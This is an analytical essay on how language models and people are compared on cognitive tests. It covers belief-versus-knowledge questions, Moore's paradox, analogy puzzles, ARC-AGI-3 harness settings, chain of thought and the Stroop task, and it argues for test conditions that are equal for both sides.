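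| Question | Accepted if p is true | Accepted if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No or Undeterminable |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No fixed answer |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No or Undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes or Undeterminable | Yes or Undeterminable |
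| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No fixed answer |

The answer key relies on a property of "know" that linguists call factivity, which means that a person can know only what is true. If the shop is open, Ana may believe that it is shut, but she cannot know that it is shut. So if James knows that Mary knows that p, then Mary knows that p, and therefore p is true.

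Nobody can know p if p is false, so the first sentence of the question must be wrong. A model that accepts that sentence should answer Yes, and one that checks the facts should answer No. Suzgun and colleagues therefore do not set a correct answer. That seems right, especially since people also use "know" loosely, as in "everyone knew the Titanic couldn't sink".

But without the false cases, it is hard to tell whether a model understands factivity. If p is a true sentence about history, the model can reason from what Mary knows, or it can ignore Mary and recall the history. Dolan reports finding both kinds of reasoning in the models' explanations. A better test would use something the model cannot check, such as whether James's keys are in the drawer. "James knows that his keys are in the drawer" implies that they are there, but "James believes that his keys are in the drawer" does not, so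 a model that understands the difference should answer Yes to the first and Undeterminable to the second.

One of the 2024 results is ambiguous for a similar reason. Models were more accurate on questions with a cue such as "I know" (92.1%) than on those without one (85.7%). Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on linguistic cues. But if people can know only truths, "I know that p" from a trustworthy speaker is a reason to think p is true, so a model that understood the verb would also be influenced by the cue.

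### "I believe" and "James believes"

Suzgun's team tested 24 models in the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. Llama 3.3 70B still confirmed 94.2% of the false beliefs.

In Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models were much better at acknowledging someone else's false beliefs than the user's. When the user said "I believe", GPT-4o and later models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and earlier models were 38.6% less likely. With "Mary believes", the reduction was 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones. The newer models confirmed 95% of other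 people's false beliefs but only 62.6% of the user's.

The 2024 version of the study found a similar gap. Its 15 models averaged 80.7% on other people's false beliefs and 54.4% on the user's. The project's leaderboard still shows these averages beside its list of the 24 models, so readers can easily mix up the two sets of results.

Adding "really" to the question, making it "Do I really believe that p?", lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. The answer key accepts both Yes and Undeterminable here, so the model was apparently answering No about a third of the time. Dolan suggests this may be a sign of superficial pattern matching. However, "really" also invites a listener to question the belief, so it might affect people's answers too.

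### Two explanations of a wrong answer

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?" Assuming the user is sincere, the model can answer yes from the first sentence alone, whether or not the belief is true.

A model that answers No may lack the concept of belief and so be unable to distinguish what the user believes from what is true. It may instead have the concept but treat the question as a request to check the claim, perhaps because its developers trained it to correct errors.

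This misreading has some basis in how people talk. People rarely say something about themselves and then ask the listener to repeat it, so a helpful listener may look for another purpose behind the question. People also often use "I believe" to make a claim cautiously. Someone who says "I believe the shop is shut" is usually talking about the shop, while "James believes the shop is shut" is more likely to be about James.

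If the models lacked the concept of belief, they should also fail when the believer is James. The newer models rarely do, which counts against this explanation. Their success does not prove that they have the concept, because a model could answer Yes just by noticing that the question repeats the previous sentence. But that shortcut would work equally well for "I", so something about the first-person question must be causing the failures. The older models did worse than the newer ones with James and Mary too, so a missing concept is harder to rule out for them.

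James Zou, the study's senior author, takes an intermediate view in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), saying that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the person they are talking to. This fits the third-person results, since a model might represent someone else's beliefs well and the user's badly. In his example, Zou tells ChatGPT that he believes the 10% claim and then asks what fraction of the brain he believes people use. He says that ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the claim is a myth instead of giving the figure.

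Other experts also differed over how deep the problem goes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School described the error as a "premature fact check". He thinks a system should first register what the speaker believes and then, if appropriate, verify it. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid said the models have a "structural weakness" in distinguishing conviction from truth. Carrasco-Farré's advice is hard to follow on KaBLE because the model has to choose one letter and cannot answer "Yes, you do, but it's a myth".

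### Telling the model not to check the facts

One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the question the same but tell the model not to check whether the claim is true. If the model has only misread the question, its answers should improve. If it lacks the concept of belief, the instruction should not help much, because the instruction does not explain what a belief is.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, ran this control on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They tested the expressions "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they told the models that fact checking was not their job, and fell to 37.2% when they instead told the models to check the facts first. The table gives the results for "believe" in five of the models.

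| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, told not to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

The Qwen model scores 33% without the instruction and is nearly perfect with it. The 33% alone would look like a serious failure to understand belief. The smallest Llama model fails most of the questions even when the claim is true, and with the instruction it still gets a third of the questions about false claims wrong, so its problem is unlikely to be only a habit of correcting people.

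The instruction to check the facts also mentioned "the user's stated belief", yet it made the models worse, so that phrase alone probably didn't give away the answer in the other instruction.

A more serious weakness is that the right answer is always Yes, so the instruction might simply make models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim moved Yes to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the letter A but not for the word "Yes". They suggest adding questions whose right answer is No. For example, a model that was merely agreeable would get "I believe that p. Do I doubt that p?" wrong.

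The models' written reasoning also suggests that they were checking claims. Nguyen and Salim had another language model classify 9,000 chains of thought by their main strategy, and in 42.9% of them it was checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those chains of thought led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The user had not asked whether this was true, but Gemma 3 12B correctly wrote that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, then answered No.

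The same habit explains the results for "seriously doubt", which reverse the pattern for "believe". Models were right 69.1% of the time when the user doubted a false claim, but only 54.4% when the user doubted a true one. A model that checks whether the doubt is justified would show this pattern, since it would agree that the user doubts a false claim and deny that the user doubts a true one.

The models' answers also depended on how confident the user claimed to be. The five largest models confirmed at least 73% of statements such as "I am 80% confident that p" even when p was false, so they could report a mistaken person's state of mind. When the user was "100% confident", the models' accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points. A number below 100 may make it clearer that the question is about the user's confidence, not the claim.

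Nguyen and Salim also reduced the claim's influence while the models were writing their answers. They did this by adjusting attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token influences the next one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at recognising false claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved little or not at all, so this result supports the misreading explanation for only one of the ten.

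### Whether training causes the corrections

Models check facts when they shouldn't, but this alone does not show that training to correct errors is the cause. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They compared pretrained models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They gave 18 models false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 forms. They counted a model as accepting this claim if it then said both that London was the capital and that Paris was not.

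The further-trained models accepted false claims less often than the pretrained ones, as the training explanation predicts. But accepting that London is the capital of France is different from acknowledging that the user thinks so. A direct test would give KaBLE's first-person questions to a pretrained model and its further-trained version, if the pretrained one could answer in the multiple-choice format.

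Du and colleagues also found that "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was one of the least persuasive forms. This is some evidence against the missing-concept explanation, because a model that could not tell belief from fact should be persuaded as easily by the brother's belief as by a plain statement of the same claim.

### The missing human scores

The 2024 KaBLE paper reports no human participants, and Nguyen and Salim tested only models. Most people would probably answer Yes to "Do I believe that p?", but some might take it as a request for correction, and more might hesitate if the question included the word "really". People did worse than critics expected on the altered false-belief stories. Researchers should therefore test people on the KaBLE questions, with and without the instruction not to check facts, before assuming that humans would score 100%.

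There are also no published KaBLE results for the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models on the KaBLE leaderboard include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models. However, they did find the problem in Qwen 3.5 models from 2026, so it is not limited to the models in the original study.

### Moore's paradox

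KaBLE tests whether a model can keep belief and fact apart, but a competent speaker also has to know how they are connected. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Yet the sentence is not a contradiction, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. Saying "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" is also fine. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, so she undermines her assertion when she denies the belief.

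Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this. They used 12 models from the Qwen 3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude families, each with and without reasoning before the answer. For each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they wrote three sentences, ending in "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They told the model that somebody called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether it made sense.

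Overall, the models accepted the "okay" sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with Moore's sentences in between. People put them in the same order in an earlier study. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning did not follow this order. Rewording Moore's sentences generally did not make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just reacting to familiar wording.

Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks her to read aloud the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Her reply makes sense because someone who reads a sentence aloud does not thereby claim that it is true. The table shows, in percentage points, how much acceptance changed when Robin was reading aloud instead of making an assertion.

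| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |

"It's my turn" is not on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it, and the classroom setting should not make the sentence more acceptable. When the models used reasoning, it didn't. Without reasoning, the setting raised acceptance a little for every sentence, but much more for the one Robin was reading. Most of the models were therefore responding to the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it.

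### A rule from a textbook

These answers match people's fairly well, but that leaves open whether the models reach them in the same way. A listener might judge Moore's sentence by considering what Robin could be thinking when she says it. To test this, Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in each of 12 situations. Separately, they asked which of the situations she might be in when she says Moore's sentence. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow the formula

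L(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S(u | s),

where S(u | s) is the probability that Robin says u in situation s, P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and L(s | u) is how likely it is after she has spoken. If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, S is 0, so L must be 0 as well and the listener should rule that situation out.

Most models did not follow this rule. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. The larger Qwen models, the Gemma models and Claude Haiku expected her to say that it was not closed, and did not expect her to say Moore's sentence. Yet when given Moore's sentence, they said she might be in this situation. With reasoning, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out.

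Part of this mismatch may come from treating "rarely" as "never". Zheng and colleagues counted a sentence as impossible if its probability was reliably below a cut-off, which ranged from 4% to 15% depending on the model. Suppose Robin would say Moore's sentence 5% of the time in one situation and 0.1% in the others. A listener who hears it should strongly suspect that Robin is in the first situation. Zheng and colleagues also compared the models with a formula rather than with people, who might be inconsistent in the same way.

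The models' written reasoning is further evidence that they applied a rule. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,741 examples of it, in which the models named Moore's paradox 47% of the time and stated that sincere assertion implies belief 48% of the time. In 70% of the examples where Robin's situation was unspecified, the models applied such a rule and rejected the sentence. They never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They treat the written reasoning as further behaviour, since it may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

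A philosophy student who had learned the rule from a textbook might write much the same. In an exam she would name Moore's paradox, explain that asserting something implies believing it, and get full marks. Nobody would conclude that she did not understand assertion. We might conclude that if she also rejected the sentence when Robin was reading it from a worksheet, because she would then know which sentences to reject but not why. Most of the models did not reject the sentence in that case.

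Claude Haiku looked more rigid when Robin had good evidence for a claim but a feeling kept her from believing it. It cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence in about half of the cases. Zheng and colleagues count these rejections as mistakes because they think Robin may assert whatever her evidence justifies. But some philosophers hold that people should assert only what they believe, and on that view the rejections are correct.

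Unlike the models, the student had spoken English for years before she took the course, and she would probably have found Moore's sentence odd before the textbook explained it. A model learns from ordinary conversation and philosophy papers together, so less famous cases would be more informative, as with the marble story. Somebody who understands what is wrong with Moore's sentence should also see what is wrong with "I promise to come, but I don't intend to", and should have no objection when an actor says it on stage. Zheng and colleagues suggest promises as a subject for future tests.

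## Experiments on reasoning, and what equal test conditions require

In the experiments on belief, a model's score often depended on whether it could write out its reasoning first and on how the researchers worded the instructions. Both matter just as much on tests of reasoning and grammar. In at least one case, a researcher reversed the result of a published comparison between people and models just by changing the test conditions.

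### Instructions, practice and ways of answering

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in difficult nested sentences. In a nested sentence such as "The keys that the man that the dogs like holds are old", a reader has to remember three subjects and match them to their verbs in reverse order, "dogs" with "like", "man" with "holds" and "keys" with "are".

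According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people in this comparison had received detailed instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models got the sentences with no explanation. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt to give the models a similar introduction, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

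A few examples are far too few to teach a model English grammar, so they probably just showed what kind of answer the researcher wanted. They could also have given away a trick, such as choosing the verb form that matches the first noun. That is worth checking, but the people's training and feedback could have given away the same trick.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) ran the comparison behind Millière and Rathkopf's grammar example. They showed models pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", asked which was better English, and told them to reply with 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. A model works through a sentence one word (strictly, one token) at a time, so

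log P(sentence) = Σ log P(wordₜ | the words before it),

and the model passes if the total is higher for the sentence with "has". For example, it might give "has" a probability of 3% after "Every child" and "have" a probability of 0.1%. It does not need to know what "better English" means or remember which sentence was number 1.

Models often did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities. Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that some of these models were fairly small, and the question is unlikely to be hard for a current model.

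Lampinen made the models' test more like the people's test, while Hu and Frank made it less like one, since nobody can read the probability of a sentence off a person's brain. Both changes made the test a fairer measure of grammar because both removed a difficulty unrelated to grammar. Conditions are equal when neither side faces an irrelevant difficulty that the other doesn't, even if the procedures differ. Which difficulties are irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants a proofreader needs a model that can answer questions about sentences, so asking the model such questions is the better test for that company.

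### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

The best-known dispute about analogies is about whether a test contains an irrelevant difficulty of this kind. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, beat people on three sets of analogy problems and came close on a fourth. One of the sets used letter strings, as in the problem where abc changes to abd.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether this ability would persist after small changes to the problems. They wrote letter-string problems with made-up alphabets, some with letters in a different order and others with symbols such as % and & in place of letters. People solved these about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

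Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the new problems require the solver to count positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run a computer program. A small example makes the extra work visible. Suppose the alphabet is

h q c m a z k t w e

and h q c changes to h q a. What does z k t change to?

The solver has to notice that only the last letter changes, then find c and a in the new alphabet and see that a comes two places after c. She then moves two places along from t, past w, to e, so the answer is z k e. A person can count the places by running a finger along the line. A model hardly needs to count with the ordinary alphabet, because its training text is full of sequences such as "c d e", but with the new alphabet it has to work out the positions.

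The wrong answers are informative too.

| Answer | How a solver could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| z k e | Found the rule and counted correctly |
| z k w | Found the rule but stopped one place short |
| z k r | Used the ordinary alphabet, in which a is two places before c |
| z k a | Copied the letter a from the example |

A solver who answers z k w has probably understood the analogy and miscounted, while one who answers z k r never switched to the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell could fairly call the second error a failure of analogical reasoning, since the point of the problem is to apply a relation such as "two places later" to an unfamiliar order.

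If counting caused the models' low scores, most of their mistakes should look like z k w. Researchers could also ask a model only which letter comes two places after t, and see whether it fails about as often as it fails the whole problem. Or they could number the letters in the alphabet, so that the model only has to add 2 to 8 and look up letter 10. If its score then rose to the level it reaches with the ordinary alphabet, counting would meet Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions for an auxiliary demand, because it would lower the score and is not part of reasoning by analogy. If the numbers made no difference, that would be evidence against Webb's explanation.

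Letting the model run code is a less clean test, because what it shows depends on what the code does. If the model writes a line that looks up the letter two places after t, it has already found the analogy itself, but if it writes a program that tries hundreds of rules until one fits, the program has done much of the work of finding the analogy.

People also have to keep track of how many steps to take, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, but they can look at the alphabet while they do it. An experimenter could hide the alphabet after a few seconds and see how many people still answered correctly. That would show how much of the human advantage comes from being able to look back.

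Webb's reply also doesn't explain all the evidence. Lewis and Mitchell altered the number puzzles and short stories from the 2023 study as well, and in most cases the models' performance again fell more than people's did. Trouble counting letters can't explain mistakes about stories. Familiarity may partly explain them. *Embers of autoregression* found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was a sequence that rarely occurs in text, even when the task was otherwise equivalent. That would be a weakness in carrying out the task, but any test with unusual answers would pick it up.

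This dispute is about GPT-3 and the GPT models that followed it, and newer systems do much better on related tests. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 all score 98.5% on the original ARC puzzles, each of which has its own rule. These puzzles differ from letter strings in a reordered alphabet, but the scores make it hard to argue that language models in general cannot apply an unfamiliar rule.

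### Right answers from unintended rules

A high score on ARC doesn't show which rules a model has found. Mitchell's group therefore gave people and three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini) a simpler set of grid puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle is about one basic concept, such as inside and outside, or horizontal and vertical. The solver had to produce the output grid and describe the rule in words.

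When people got the grid right, they described the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. At that rate, a model that got 80 of 100 grids right would have described the intended rule for about 56 of them.

Some of the other descriptions were wrong. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 described a rule that ignored orientation and did not fit the examples. The rule happened to produce the right grid, so scoring based on grids alone counts the answer as a success.

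Other rules fit every example but did not use the concept the puzzle's author had in mind. Mitchell calls these "correct but unintended". They tended to rely on details such as individual colours or the layout of the grid. Some used the digits that stood for the colours. In the puzzle about orientation, Gemini found a rule about these digits that fit all the examples, and then produced the wrong grid.

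An unintended rule is not obviously an error, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the gaps are 2, 4 and 6. Answering 14 is not a mistake in logic. In the letter-string problem above, "change the last letter to a" fits the only example, so even z k a is not strictly wrong. People expect 16 and z k e because they find those rules more natural, and the people who write the puzzles share that preference.

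Whether an unintended rule counts as a success depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A solver who finds one has found a rule that fits, but she hasn't shown that she forms the same concepts as other people. Mitchell cares about shared concepts because they help predict how a system will behave in new situations. A researcher could test for them by giving the solver more grids by the same author. A rule about what lies inside a shape will still work if the shape is green instead of blue, but a rule that depends on blue being coded as 1 may not.

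Gemini's rule may have been numerical because the model was given numbers, while the people in the study saw colours. A numerical pattern is a sensible thing to look for in rows of numbers, and people might do the same if they had to work from them. Nobody can tell how much of the gap between 90% and 70% comes from the format until people have tried the puzzles in both formats. Researchers could also give a model the same puzzle several times, with different digits for the colours each time, so that only a rule about shapes would fit every version.

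Mitchell's group also tried the obvious remedy of showing the models pictures. The models got most of these puzzles wrong, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then could not carry it out, for example because they misjudged how many rows and columns the grid had. Finding the size of a grid is easy for people and has little to do with understanding the rule. So scoring the grids gave o3 credit for a wrong rule and gave no credit to a model that had worked out the right one.

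All of this assumes that the models used the rules they described. As evidence, Mitchell reports that a model's rule almost always matched the grid it produced, even when the grid was wrong. The descriptions were therefore probably related to the answers, but a model could still produce a grid in some other way and then describe a rule that fits it, as people sometimes do when they explain their own choices.

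### ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games that people can solve

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the single grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games.

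That does not mean a typical person would solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions in San Francisco where members of the public saw each game once and had a single attempt at it. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. So "100%" means that each game can be completed by some people with no special training. In the forum post *momom2's shortform*, momom2 estimated from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. This rough estimate suggests that a model that scores 60% may be about as good at these games as an ordinary player.

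ARC Prize also left out games that people found too hard, but not games that machines found too hard. This suits its aim of measuring what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and human abilities. It also makes a low score weak evidence of how a model compares with people overall, since one could just as easily collect tasks that every model solves and most people do not. A high score is harder to dismiss, because the model has succeeded on tasks that somebody else chose to suit people.

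The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, ARC Prize's baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model gets no bonus for beating the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and later levels carry more weight. The forum post complained that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it gets (20/40)² = 25% for that level, so a model can complete a game and still get a low score.

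When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. It traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

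On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and older parts of the record were summarised instead of cut off. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

In September, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, under two conditions, called Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned.

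| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's score depended more on what it could carry over from one move to the next than on how hard it reasoned about each move. With the adapter, even the lowest reasoning setting scored far higher than the highest setting without it. The best adapter score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard score.

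By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's list of results gives it 97.72%, apparently with an adapter of its own. So Claude scored higher than GPT-6.2 on the Standard harness but lower when both apparently used adapters.

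### Which setup is fair

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things, and it now reports results from both. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface so that models can be compared. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. This division is sensible, though the same interface can still suit one company's model better than another's. The Decoder mentions a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some useful features.

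The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their thinking between moves. Playing under the Standard harness is a bit like playing chess with amnesia, when all you have left after each move is a notepad on which you may have written your plan. Most people would probably do badly under those conditions too. But the Standard harness also gives the model an advantage, since the human players had no notepad. Neither setup reproduces the human conditions exactly, but remembering what you were just thinking is so basic to how people play that a test without it is a strange comparison.

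ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the engineers who built the software around it. In a trial with Duke University, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a game that was already known, using a hand-crafted harness. Such a harness can contain advice about the game, while keeping the model's own reasoning adds no information about the game that the model did not find out for itself. The worry therefore applies much more to the Duke harness than to the adapter.

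GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% both came from a harness, because a model cannot play without software that shows it the game. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests that only one of them belonged to the model. The more useful criticism is that people often quoted the 99.9% without saying how ARC Prize had obtained it. Comparing that score directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would exaggerate how much the model had improved, because part of the difference came from the harness.

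With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This makes it unlikely that the model succeeded by trying moves at random. ARC Prize found that a frontier model that works out how a game behaves usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

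### Chain of thought, and pen and paper

How much reasoning a model may write out before it answers affects the verdict in much the same way. Millière and Rathkopf cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who raised a model's scores on hard mathematics and science questions just by letting it write a longer chain of thought. A researcher who allowed only a short one might have concluded that the model could not solve such problems.

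A student multiplying 47 by 36 with pen and paper can write down 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two results to get 1,692. A model that writes the same lines can also use them when it produces the answer.

Denying a model a chain of thought is like taking away a student's paper in that both lose a place to store results, but the model loses more. The student can still think for a minute, while the model gets only one run of the network before it has to start its answer. Forbidding it to write is therefore closer to making a person answer in a fraction of a second. If a model must answer at once and people can take their time, the test conditions are not equal, even if nobody writes anything down.

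In the CogToM benchmark and the false-belief study by Trott and colleagues, the models had to answer immediately. Their scores are still useful, but people taking a reading test do not have to answer immediately.

A written record can also give a model an unfair advantage. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, including one in which people repeat a list of digits from memory. On lists of nine digits, the models got 75.0% right and people 32.7%. But the digits were still in the models' input, so the models were copying rather than remembering, and the paper does not treat these scores as measures of memory capacity. More surprisingly, the models did worse than people when they had to give three digits in reverse order, scoring 61.1% compared with 96.1%, even though the list was still in their input.

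Whether to allow written working should depend on the ability being tested. Written working defeats the purpose of a memory test, but we readily say that a student who multiplies on paper can multiply. Tests of analogy seem to be like tests of multiplication, since we don't think less of a person's insight because she made notes.

The amount of computation a system gets also matters. A pre-release version of o3 scored 87.5% on 100 ARC puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. With that much computation, a system might try a great many rules, and readers can't tell from the score alone how many it tried. A result is therefore more informative if the researcher reports how the score changes with the budget, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra.

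In another ARC Prize experiment, GPT-6 Astra had a more powerful aid than written notes, because it could write and run its own programs. For one maze-like game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols' movements. Writing such programs takes considerable ability, but it is not quite the same ability as finding one's way through a maze. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no code interpreter. People who could program might have done something similar if they had been allowed to.

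### The Stroop task and automatic reading

The Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, relies on literate adults' habit of reading words automatically. A person sees the word BLUE in red ink and has to say "red". The word interferes, so they answer more slowly than when the word and the ink match. Psychologists use this delay to measure executive control, which includes the ability to hold back an automatic response. Someone who cannot read would have no trouble with the task, but that would not be evidence of excellent executive control.

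Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan (2026) gave the task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using images of lists with up to 40 words. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that, on lists of mismatched words, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude's accuracy was steady up to 20 words and fell to 24% at 40. People stay accurate even on long lists. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

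The researchers also tried lists in which strings of X's replaced the words. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that the models named those colours almost perfectly. This shows that the models could identify the colours and get through a long list, and it supports the idea that the words were interfering. Patel argues that reading is automatic for these models too, because they have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours. In his view, they lack a mechanism for making an instruction override the habit.

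Allan (2026), in *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, notes that GPT-5 in its thinking mode can write and run code that solves the task flawlessly. Patel objects that code avoids the conflict instead of resolving it, and compares this to a person blurring her vision so that she cannot read the word. He is right to exclude such methods if the aim is to measure resistance to a habit, but there is no reason to exclude them if the aim is to find out whether a system can report the colours on a page. Patel does not claim that language models cannot do the task, and he expects that more training would let them handle longer lists.

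Instructions can also matter a great deal here. *CogBattery* and the Patel study used fixed tasks, but *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B with two wordings of the instructions. The model named the ink colour of mismatched words 60.0% of the time with one wording and 31.1% with the other, which explicitly told it to ignore the written word.

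Turning the task into text changes it even more. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written colour label, so the model had to name the label and ignore the word. Their models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the label and the word matched to 55.5% when they did not. For people, who had seen real colours, it fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models had trouble following the instruction, but because both the word and the label are text, their version lacks the competition between reading a word and seeing a colour that the human test depends on.

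## Statistical evidence on whether a score means the same for people and models

Hou and colleagues visibly changed the Stroop task when they replaced its coloured ink with written labels. But even when a test's wording stays the same, its scores can mean something different for new test-takers, because they may arrive at their answers in a different way. Psychologists face this problem when they use the same questionnaire with different groups of people, and they have statistical methods for detecting it.

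### How psychologists calibrate a test

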